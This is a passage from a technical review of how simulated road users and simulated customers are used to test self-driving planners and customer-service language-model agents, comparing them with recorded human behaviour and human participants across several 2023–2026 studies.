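For a pedestrian, the language model outputs a direction and a speed. It may add an action, such as picking up a parcel, or a gesture or a few words to people nearby. A small network trained on 1.4 million recorded pedestrian paths turns this output into smooth movement. For a driver, the model selects a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and the simulator carries it out. In ten types of scenario where a program could check what happened, the agents did what the scenario required in 88.9% of runs, compared with 65.3% for a smaller language model.

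In this design, several parties can respond to one another and to the tested car, with no objective that steers them towards a crash. But Gu and colleagues used it in full for only part of their benchmark. For the scenarios that test collisions, they ran the language models in advance, three times per scenario, and replayed the resulting pedestrian movements for every planner. The pedestrians had therefore responded to one another but couldn't respond to the planner under test. The other cars followed a simple rule for keeping their distance. Gu and colleagues used replay to save computing time. One evaluation took 1.5 hours with replay, while one on the live scenarios took 15.1 hours on eight graphics cards.

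The planners did poorly on the collision scenarios. A run's score is its progress along the route multiplied by its safety, and a run scores zero if the tested car is at fault in a crash. The best of eight planners, PDM Hybrid, averaged 0.651. Diffusion Planner made the most progress (0.935) but had a safety score of only 0.425, and averaged 0.373 overall. Gu and colleagues describe a gap between these results and performance on standard benchmarks, but they don't give the same planners' scores on ordinary nuPlan scenes, so the size of the drop is unknown. It would be easy to measure by removing the added road users from the same 230 scenes and rerunning the planners.

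In the live scenarios, the tested car can negotiate in a simple way by honking. It may have to honk to get through a crowd around a street performer, but it loses points for honking at a police officer or an injured cyclist. A rule-based planner scored 0.353. Adding a language model to make decisions about honking and changing lanes raised the score to 0.389. When the language model could also decide to stop, the car entered forbidden areas much less often, but it made so little progress that the score fell to 0.309. The stronger planners from the collision scenarios weren't tested in the live ones, so nobody knows how they would perform among people who respond to them.

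Two features of the method limit what it can discover. The first is the two-second interval between decisions. A car at 36 km/h covers 20 metres in that time, so a simulated pedestrian may notice it braking only after it has stopped. A mutual hesitation between the two can easily be over by then. The second is that the annotators rewrote the instructions until the behaviour was stable and matched the intended scenario. This makes the benchmark fair, but it removes unexpected behaviour that a search for unknown interactions should keep. A second set of runs with looser instructions, and a program that flags unusual outcomes, would suit such a search better.

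### What a crash is worth without a frequency

None of these methods estimates how often its crashes would happen on real roads, because none has the weights that dense reinforcement learning uses to correct its results. The number of crashes a method generates therefore doesn't show whether that kind of crash happens every day or once in a century.

Generated scenes can reveal defects worth repairing even when no one knows how common those scenes are. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) generated scenes that targeted the weaknesses of two driving models, then retrained the models on them. In a separate closed-loop test, the first model's collision rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and the second's from 37.5% to 19.2%, while their normal driving stayed largely the same. Retraining on adversarial scenes that didn't target a particular model was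 less reliable. It reduced the first model's rate to 19.1% but didn't reduce the second's, which was 38.8%.

However, a car retrained on one generator's crashes may fit that generator too closely. Nie and colleagues trained cars with several kinds of attack and tested each car against both its own kind and others. The car trained with CAT crashed least against CAT's attacks (29.8%), and the car trained with a simple rule-based attacker crashed least against that attacker (29.3%). The car trained with SAGE came second in both tests (30.7% and 33.4%), while a car with no adversarial training crashed in about 46% of cases in each. Most of the benefit therefore carries over to other artificial attacks, though all of these attacks have a single attacker. Engineers who retrain a car on one generator's crashes should also test it against attacks from a different generator.

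The number of crashes is also a poor measure of the number of defects. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPHINX* that two scenarios with the same collision score can have different causes, such as late recognition of a car and unstable steering. A search that rewards only the score may keep finding whichever weakness is easiest to exploit, or a loophole in the simulator. Engineers therefore need to sort the crashes by cause before counting them, because five hundred crashes that all come from braking too late for a cut-in are one defect.

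## How simulated drivers and pedestrians compare with recorded ones

Engineers need other road users in the simulation, whatever method they use to find rare situations. Their behavior comes from four main sources: recordings, a formula for following the car ahead, neural networks that imitate recorded traffic, and neural networks that learned to drive among copies of themselves. Each source has its own typical error, and the choice of source can change which driving system looks safest.

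### Road users who don't respond

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that log replay makes other road users seem much more aggressive than real people, because they stay on their recorded paths whatever happens around them.

Replay also makes it hard to say who caused a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) examined all 15 collisions of Apple's driving software in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was standing still or swerving to avoid the pedestrian. Nine came from sensor noise or impossible starting positions, such as another car inside the tested one. Many researchers therefore count only collisions that the tested car caused. This removes false alarms, but it still misses crashes that another road user's response to the tested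 car would have caused.

A driving network trained among replayed road users can also overfit to their behavior. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained some networks only against recordings. These networks caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replayed scenes, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes where copies of the same network drove the other cars.

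### Road users who respond to the car ahead

The usual alternative is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 that sets a car's acceleration:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v ÷ v_0)^δ − (s* ÷ s)²].

Here v is the car's speed, v_0 the speed its driver would like to reach, a the maximum acceleration, and s the gap to the car ahead. The exponent δ, usually 4, determines how the acceleration tapers off near v_0. The desired gap s* is

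s* = s_0 + v × T + v × Δv ÷ (2√(a × b)),

where s_0 is the gap at a standstill, T the time gap the driver likes to keep, Δv the speed at which the car is closing in, and b a comfortable braking rate.

For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 10 metres a second, one behind the other, and the driver behind would like to go at 15. With a = 1, s_0 = 2 and T = 1.5, the desired gap is 17 metres. If the actual gap is 34 metres, the car behind accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared. At 17 metres it slows down slightly (−0.2), and at 8.5 metres it brakes hard (−3.2).

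An IDM car gives way readily to anything in front of it in its lane and ignores everything else, because the formula contains nothing about cars to the side, pedestrians on the kerb or who has priority. This explains why Montali and colleagues call IDM cars "overly accommodating", while *nuPlan-R* shows one forcing its way through a junction as if the tested car weren't there.

In Waymax, another simulator, IDM controls only the cars' speed, and the cars follow the paths of recorded drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues counted 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes there, and blamed 55.6% of them on unavoidable behaviour by IDM cars, such as swerving into the tested car. They considered only five collisions both avoidable and the tested car's fault. They were judging their own software, but they published videos of every case.

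### Road users who imitate recordings

Imitation models learn from recordings what people tend to do next. SMART, a widely used one, divides movement into half-second pieces and predicts the next piece for every road user, much as a language model predicts the next word. The simulator carries out the predicted movements, and SMART predicts again from the new positions.

The typical error is drift. A network that learned from recordings has seen few cars in odd positions, so a small mistake puts its car in an unfamiliar position, where the next prediction is worse. A 2-centimetre error that grows by 5% every tenth of a second reaches about a metre in eight seconds. As with generated video, training a network on its own output reduces drift. *nuPlan-R* ran its learned cars for eight seconds and found that 4.79% left the drivable area, compared with 4.36% in the recordings. It simulates only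 the cars most relevant to the tested one and replays the others, which also limits drift.

Pedestrians are harder to simulate than drivers, and many benchmarks follow Karnchanachari and colleagues in replaying recorded ones. Gu and colleagues found that their simulated pedestrians, which follow a language model's decisions, walked at an average of 2.04 metres a second, compared with 0.97 for those in nuPlan's recordings. The unusual scenarios may have given some of the simulated pedestrians a reason to hurry, but walking twice as fast leaves a driver half the time to react.

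Simulated pedestrians accelerated at nearly the same rate as recorded ones (2.90 and 2.96 metres per second squared), but this is weak evidence that they move realistically. A person accelerating at that rate would reach walking speed in less than half a second, so the recorded figure probably consists largely of jitter in the tracking. The model may match it by reproducing sensor errors.

### Road users who learn from one another

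In *self-play*, one neural network controls all the road users and learns from rewards, without any recordings. Apple's simulator Gigaflow puts up to 150 road users on a map and sends them to random destinations. They gain reward for arriving and lose it for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh movements. Each road user has its own weights for these rewards, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. None of them can see the others' weights or destinations.

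A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres and costs less than $5 per million kilometres. The simulated cars learned to take turns when lanes merge, clear occasional gridlocks and turn around in front of an accident. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. Cars in the left lane got through only sometimes after about 3 million kilometres of training, but every car got through after 90 million.

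This is a strong argument for self-play as a source of interactive situations. The interactions can last much longer than a nine-second recording, they arise without a script, and there is no recorded path to drift away from. The same network also beat the best specialised systems on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of them.

The paper by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues is weaker evidence about driving among people. Its abstract describes the network as performing well "amidst human drivers", but the nuPlan and Waymax tests only start from recorded scenes, and versions of IDM then control the other cars. The paper also reports more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, in a simulation where the researchers had reduced the random disturbances and set every driver's weights to put safety first. The figure therefore measures how well careful copies of one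 driver avoid incidents with each other. The researchers say that claims about real roads must wait until someone transfers the network to them.

Road users trained by self-play typically err by agreeing on conventions that people don't share. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a similar but much smaller network on a map of Tartu in Estonia. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the lines from the network changed the outcome in only one encounter, so the cars were settling who went first without using the rule that people use.

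Their network had no reward for obeying those lines, so the result shows that safe self-play doesn't produce a traffic rule by itself. It doesn't show that Gigaflow's cars ignore the lines. At red lights, the penalty applied only to crossing the line in the car's own lane, so the car sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming lane.

In other runs, the network's car tried to pass another car while a rule-based car was coming the other way. The network's car and the oncoming car both braked in time, but then neither moved. This looks like the kind of rare interactive situation engineers are searching for, but a human driver might have ended it by reversing a few metres. Engineers can't tell whether the standoff is a real danger or a quirk of the two programs until they know what a person would do.

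### Keeping self-play close to people

Cornelisse and colleagues suggest correcting this by first training a small network to imitate a small amount of recorded driving, then running self-play with a penalty for departing from what that network would do. The only other rewards are +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

| Training | Collisions the car caused among replayed road users | Average time to finish a scene |
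|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 3.8 seconds |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of recorded driving | 0.7% | 6.4 seconds |

The recorded driving also made the crashes less severe. With three hours of it, 2.0% of the crashes the car caused exceeded 15 miles an hour in impact severity, compared with 23.3% for self-play alone. *SPACeR* (2025) uses the same idea with a large imitation model instead of the small one.

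Half an hour of recordings is clearly enough to teach a network ordinary driving, but it teaches the network very little about rare behaviour. It amounts to 200 nine-second scenes, so a behaviour that occurs in one scene out of 10,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing. Cornelisse and colleagues also used only the path of the self-driving car that made each recording, so the network never imitated the impatient or distracted drivers around that car.

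Gigaflow's varied weights produce reckless drivers, who are useful for stress testing, but nobody chose the weights to match how common such drivers are in real traffic. In the Tartu study, one driver in ten had a collision weight below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. These drivers took part in 49% of collisions, although only 19% of random pairs would include one. A low collision weight also doesn't describe a distracted driver, since someone looking at a phone doesn't care less about crashing. The simulated pedestrians are even less realistic because, as *SHRED* (2026) notes, Gigaflow moves them with the same equations as its vehicles. The equations are for wheeled vehicles, so a pedestrian can't step sideways. *SHRED* gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving.

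### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

Since 2023, Waymo has run a public competition, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, to measure how closely simulated road users resemble recorded ones. The score works as follows:

1. The model receives 1.1 seconds of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds for up to 128 road users. It does this 32 times.
2. For each road user, the scoring program measures nine features. Four describe its motion (speed, acceleration and their equivalents for turning). Three describe interaction (distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision), and two describe the map (distance to the road's edge and leaving the road).
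3. It turns the 32 simulations into a histogram for each feature and looks up the probability of what the recorded road user did.
4. It averages the results over all nine features and all scenes. Collisions and leaving the road count double.

A model that copies the recording exactly still scores below 1, because the histograms ignore when something happens. If a recorded car spends half its time at 5 metres a second and half at 10, a perfect copy gives each speed a probability of 0.5. In the first year, copied recordings scored 0.722, the best model scored 0.645, and cars that kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287.

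Waymo has changed the formula since then, so scores from different years aren't comparable. The 2025 version also covers running red lights, for example. Under that version, cars that keep their speed and direction score 0.3985. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports that imitation models hold most of the top places on the 2025 leaderboard and that its own model scores 0.7145. Cornelisse and colleagues measured 0.755 for a version of SMART, 0.725 for self-play with half an hour of recorded driving, and 0.680 for self-play alone.

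Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, give the fullest comparison with recorded behaviour. They used the 2024 formula on 1,000 random Waymo scenes:

| Road users | Combined score | Motion | Interaction | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| IDM | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Self-play with mixed driving styles | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
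| Self-play with a simple reward | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Random movement | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

SMART is clearly the most realistic, but its lead over IDM is twice as large for motion (0.12) as for interaction (0.06). Much of the combined score therefore rewards speeding up and slowing down as people do. The Challenge also lets participants control the self-driving car in each scene with their own model, so it doesn't test how the simulated road users respond to a car that drives in an unfamiliar way. Montali and colleagues suggest using separate driving software to test this. *RLFTSim* (2026) trains its road users with the score as the reward, and a higher score is weaker evidence of realism once models are trained to raise it.

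### What a good average can hide

Suppose that in one scene out of 10,000 a driver reverses out of a junction, and that a model never produces this. Even if the model scores 0 in that scene and 0.75 in all others, its average is

0.9999 × 0.75 = 0.749925.

It loses 0.000075. The gap between 0.7145 and the 0.7030 of SceneDiffuser, another model in the 2025 results, is about 150 times as large.

If nothing in the starting scene indicates that the reversal is coming, even a perfect model produces it in only one simulation out of 10,000. The 32 simulations of that scene then have a 0.3% chance of containing it, so the perfect model almost always gets the same poor result as the model that never reverses.

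The difference can have a large effect on safety estimates. Suppose the tested car crashes in one in ten of the scenes with a reversing driver and in one in 100,000 of the others. The true crash rate is then about two in 100,000 scenes, with half of it due to reversing drivers. A simulation without them gives a rate of one in 100,000, so a loss of realism too small to notice halves the estimated risk.

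Montali and colleagues report that some participants' models filtered out simulated futures with collisions, which improves the score because the recordings contain so few. They object that some real drivers are distracted, and that a bad driving system should collide with some of them in simulation. If a filter also removes crashes that the tested car caused, the car looks safer than it is. More recordings of ordinary traffic would help only slowly because, as Lu and colleagues note, such datasets seldom contain accidents. Generators designed to produce crashes fill that gap, but they don't show how often those crashes would happen.

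### Changing only the other road users

*nuPlan-R* tested the same driving systems in the same difficult scenes twice, first among IDM cars and then among learned ones. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| What drives the tested car | Among IDM cars | Among learned cars |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded human's path | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules with learned adjustments) | 76.07 | 67.44 |
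| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |

In the difficult scenes, the ranking reversed when learned cars replaced IDM cars, so an engineer would choose one of the learned systems instead of a rule-based one. The effect was much smaller in random scenes, where PDM-Closed stayed ahead of both learned systems (90.62 against 88.46 for the better one).

The learned cars are probably more realistic than the IDM cars, but the ranking of planners among them may not be right, because the comparison isn't neutral. PDM-Closed plans with IDM's own formula, which should help it among IDM cars, while Diffusion-Planner uses the same type of neural network as the learned traffic. The human's own path scores much better among the learned cars, but it also has an advantage there, because the less relevant cars in *nuPlan-R* are replayed and so already fit around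 it.

Distelzweig and colleagues tested five driving systems in eight kinds of traffic. In interactive scenes, their self-play system scored 59.5 among cars that used the same network, 46.7 among IDM cars and 38.8 among replayed ones. It caused almost no collisions among cars that used the same network and at least ten times as many among IDM cars, and longer training didn't close the gap. The system had a simple reward and no variation in driving style. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's varied reward weights an effective, though expensive, remedy.

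Gentler traffic wasn't always easier. PDM-Closed scored 34.0 among aggressive cars but only 16.5 among cautious ones, because hesitant cars blocked its way and it cannot change lanes. Engineers who make simulated drivers more polite as a precaution may therefore cause different failures. It is sensible to test a car in several kinds of traffic and investigate any result that appears in only one of them.

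### People around driverless cars

Recordings of ordinary traffic can't show how people treat a car with nobody at the wheel. A pedestrian who trusts the car to stop may step out in front of it, and a driver who looks for a nod won't get one. Waymo's recordings are a partial exception because every scene includes the self-driving car that recorded it, but if someone was sitting behind the wheel, people nearby had little reason to act differently.

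The criterion for unsafe pedestrians in Waymo's collection of rare driving suggests that some people act differently around self-driving cars. But a hand-picked collection can't show how common this is, or whether the same people would have acted the same way in front of a human driver.

A direct comparison would count how often people step out in front of cars with and without a visible driver, at the same crossings and times of day. If the true rates were one and two in 1,000 encounters, researchers would need about 23,500 encounters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large fleet could collect that many, but the difference may change as people get used to driverless cars. Until someone measures it, engineers can double or triple the rate at which simulated pedestrians step out and check whether the car still passes the test.

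## Experiments comparing simulated users with people

Evaluators of language-model agents have the same problem with simulated customers that driving engineers have with simulated pedestrians. Comparing simulated customers with people is easier, though, because anyone with a keyboard can take the simulated customer's place while the agent and the task stay the same. In early 2026, two research groups made this comparison using τ-bench, a 2024 customer-service test that preceded τ²-Bench and its telephone problems.

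### How τ-bench works

τ-bench has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. Each task involves

- an agent, which can look up and change records in a database through software tools,
- the company's policies, which the agent must follow,
- a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the customer from instructions the agent can't see, and
- an automatic check, which compares the final database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer wanted.

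In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The task fails if the agent ignores this condition, but it can also fail if the customer forgets to mention it, and the result of the check is the same in both cases.

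### 451 people and 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 adults in the United States play the customers. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

To compare the two, they defined the User-Sim Index (USI), the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

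USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)] ÷ 6.

D1 to D4 compare habits of conversation. If a simulator shows a habit at rate M and people show it at rate H, the score for that habit is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H).

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, so GPT-4o scores 100 × (2 × 15.3) ÷ (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48, for politeness. *Eval* compares the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent in a survey. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people across five levels of task difficulty.

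The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1. The "people" column shows how closely the three groups of participants matched one another:

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: style (length, politeness) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| D2: how much information comes when | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| D3: uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| D4: reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
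| Eval: ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
| 100 × (1 − ECE): agent's success | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |
| USI | 92.7 | 76.0 | 16.7 |

Style accounts for over 40% of the gap, and the agent's success for about 4%. A low index therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a simulator gives the wrong success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an index of 60.3, but its calibration error (0.081) is the same as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 has a higher index, 73.5, but about twice the error (0.172). Newer models aren't reliably more humanlike. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

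The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". Success rates were lower with the four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, not to realism. They are probably right, but some of the high rates may likewise come from simulators retaining every detail of their instructions, not from their politeness.

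"Success" here means passing the automatic check, but the participants often disagreed with it. They considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

### What simulated customers do differently

Of the messages people typed, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. The participant needed eight turns and GPT-4o needed three.

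Simulators also tend to disclose too much at once. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, gave 4.8 identifying details per message, such as order numbers and email addresses, while people gave 2.6. If a simulated customer supplies everything unasked, evaluators can't tell whether the agent would have asked for it. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, found that early disclosure hardly changed the success rate, but the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls on average in successful conversations. The success rate can therefore be right even though the test skips part of the agent's work.

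Simulators can express uncertainty more or less often than people do. GPT-4o hedged in 14.6% of its messages and UserLM-8B in 3.0%, compared with 7.3% for people. UserLM-8B also used phrases such as "definitely" in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

People are blunter than GPT-4o when something goes wrong. In one conversation, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation, and the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. In the same task, GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, asked for help and moved on to a request about baggage. Overall, GPT-4o switched to another approach in 19.1% of its messages and people in 8.4%. This is the weakest of the four comparisons, because the program counts phrases such as "instead" in all messages, not just those that follow an agent's error.

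Zhou and colleagues tried to repair these habits with a prompt. It asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. They tested it on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
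| Uncertain messages | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages that change the approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Politeness and early disclosure improved, but the simulated users expressed too much uncertainty, and asking them for frustration produced less emotion than before. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. A better prompt may exist, as Zhou and colleagues point out, but correcting one habit can easily make another worse.

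### Too easy on some tasks and too hard on others

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on the 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Developers could therefore raise an agent's score by nearly nine points by changing the simulated customer, without improving the agent. Jain and Sandhu found a larger difference between simulators, 15.2 points, on 375 tasks.

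For the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 shop tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty. The level was the number of successes in five simulated runs. They recruited about 40 people for most groups, and each person did four tasks. In the United States they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

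| Participants | Agent's success | Average gap to simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Even a perfect simulator would show a gap of roughly 5 points by chance, because each group had only about 27 conversations per level. The differences between countries could also be due to chance, but the difference between dialects is statistically significant across all ages. It is largest among people over 55 (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 AAVE speakers of that age took part. A simulator that imitates only the average customer would miss this difference.

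Averaged over all difficulty levels, the agent succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with Americans and 50% with simulated users, a figure that the researchers' choice of tasks determined. The difference was in the expected direction, but it was small partly because larger errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded in five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderate tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users but only 39.0% of the time with people.

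Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the tasks were selected. An agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has about a 17% chance (0.7^5) of failing five times in a row. If every true rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely beforehand, agents would succeed on average in 14% (1 ÷ 7) of further simulated runs on tasks with no successes in five runs, and in 57% (4 ÷ 7) on tasks with three. Selection may therefore explain nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks but very little of the gap on moderate ones. With three tasks per level, neither gap is measured precisely.

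Simulated users also differ from people in who causes the failures, so calling them "too easy" is incomplete even apart from the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind to determine who caused the failure. With simulated users, the agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures and the user alone caused 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. Simulated customers mostly state their wishes precisely, whereas people misread their instructions or leave something out, so the agent's own mistakes make up more of the failures in simulation. Developers who see only the simulated failures may correct the agent's tool calls but never teach it to ask the follow-up question that would catch a customer's omission.

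An agent can also have the same success rate in two tests but fail on different tasks. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) therefore check whether the agent succeeds on the same tasks and fails in the same ways with simulated users as it did in 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. The simulators that conversed most like people were not always the best at reproducing the agent's failures.

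Seshadri and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap with prompts, with mixed results. Limiting politeness reduced the gap by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical local name and a home in Mumbai reduced the gap by 7.9 points for Indian participants, but the Kenyan equivalent increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan participants.

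### Profiles of real people

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) copies traits from real people instead of inventing them, using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. For each of 7,275 people, GPT-4o wrote a manual of up to 15 commands with examples, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation. The simulator receives a manual along with its task.

GPT-4o then judged whether simulated conversations matched the originals in five respects. Using a manual raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched in 93% of cases with or without a manual. The average for the other four respects, which concern manner and style, rose from about 7% to 33%, which is a large improvement but still leaves two thirds unmatched.

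On τ-bench, the manuals lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks across six simulator models. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as realistic friction, but it may be due to chance, since three runs with different random manuals differed by 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on retail tasks. The largest retail drop, 15.5 points, came from gpt-oss-20b, which they say ignores the manuals entirely. Without that model, the average drop is 1.1 points on retail tasks and 5.3 on airline tasks.

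The individual failures are more informative:

- A terse customer wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four reservations instead of two.
- A customer wrote "GIMME A REFUND PLS", and the agent took the request for compensation as a request to cancel.
- A hesitant customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

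The first two failures are interactive because neither the customer's manner nor the agent's readiness to act would have caused them on its own. The third is not evidence against the agent, because the simulated customer failed to play its role.

Zhu and colleagues also found simulated customers who were artificially difficult. Some of the original τ-bench instructions give the customer a mood. When one called for an "extremely distraught" customer, Llama 3 added stage directions such as sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was upset. Removing these moods raised average success in the shop from 61.4% to 68.4%.

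The manuals mainly correct the simulated users' style. They list a person's recurring habits, though 66% of the people contributed only one conversation. Using thousands of manuals adds variety, which sometimes produces an unusual combination, such as the terse customer and the hasty agent. But a manual can't show how someone responds to a rare event, such as an agent canceling the wrong flight, unless it happened in the recorded chats.

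### Meeting an unfamiliar bad agent

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested how simulated users react to an agent unlike any in their training data. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes. About one task in five went to a deliberately bad agent, which misunderstood keywords, focused on trivial details and used a worse search. The participants reported more frustration with it (0.16 against 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1) and less satisfaction (0.23 against 0.38).

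The researchers compared three simulators. The first had only a prompt, the second was also given three similar human conversations at each turn, and the third was trained on the human conversations. For this test, the second and third had access only to conversations with the good agent. When talking to the bad agent, they showed more frustration, asked more questions and accepted fewer recommendations, much as people did. The simulator with only a prompt stayed "unnaturally polite and patient", as Meshi and Goldman (2026) write in Google's announcement of *ConvApparel*.

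None of the three passed for human. A program trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones gave the simulated ones an average probability of 0.004 of being real. This may matter less than it seems, because unusual wording can reveal a simulator even if it doesn't affect the agent. A much simpler program that looked only at words and pairs of words was right 92% of the time.

This experiment comes closer to rare conduct than the other two repairs, because the simulator has to react to something its data don't contain. But the good agent also frustrated people sometimes, so the data probably included some annoyed customers, and the simulators only had to produce a known reaction more often. Meshi and colleagues tried only one kind of bad agent, so they don't know how their simulators would react to, for example, one that repeats itself or talks too much.

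### Simulated users who change to fit the agent

Evaluators often use simulated users to compare two versions of an agent. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, argue that the two versions may then talk to different kinds of users, an effect they call *user drift*. Suppose the agent is a health coach and the prompt describes the simulated user only as a 30-year-old man. If the coach uses technical terms, the language model playing the user may infer that he is a serious athlete and continue in that role. If the coach uses general terms, the model may play someone who hardly exercises.

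In an invented example, athletes are satisfied 90% of the time and other people 50%, whichever coach they have. If the technical coach meets athletes in 80% of conversations and the other coach in 20%, their satisfaction rates are

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58%.

The technical coach seems 24 points better, although the two are equally good.

To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated users about things the agent can't have changed, such as their race or political party. If the answers differ between the two versions by more than chance would explain, the users have drifted. This happened with most of the models they tested, both in opinion surveys that began with a leading statement and in conversations with an agent that praised or criticised a book or film.

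Their remedy is to ask the simulated users in both conditions about further traits, pick one of the answers at random, and add it to the description for both. This reduced drift for many models but hardly at all for GPT-OSS-20B. Questions closely related to the topic helped most, while questions about region, income and education at first increased drift for some models in the surveys. Lin and colleagues warn that a longer description also narrows the range of people the model plays. The remedy may therefore remove some of the unusual people.

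Drift may also hide interactive failures. A technical coach fails with a beginner who can't follow him and doesn't say so. If the simulated beginner starts responding like an athlete as soon as the coach talks, that failure never occurs. Lin and colleagues didn't test this, but evaluators could by setting the user's level of knowledge in the prompt and checking it again at the end.

### Average style and rare conduct

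Several researchers measure how much of people's behaviour a simulator covers. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) distinguishes low recall, when a simulator lacks behaviour that people show, from low precision, when it shows behaviour that people don't. One of its measures, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, captures both, but like the realism scores for simulated drivers, it hardly changes when a simulator omits rare behaviour.

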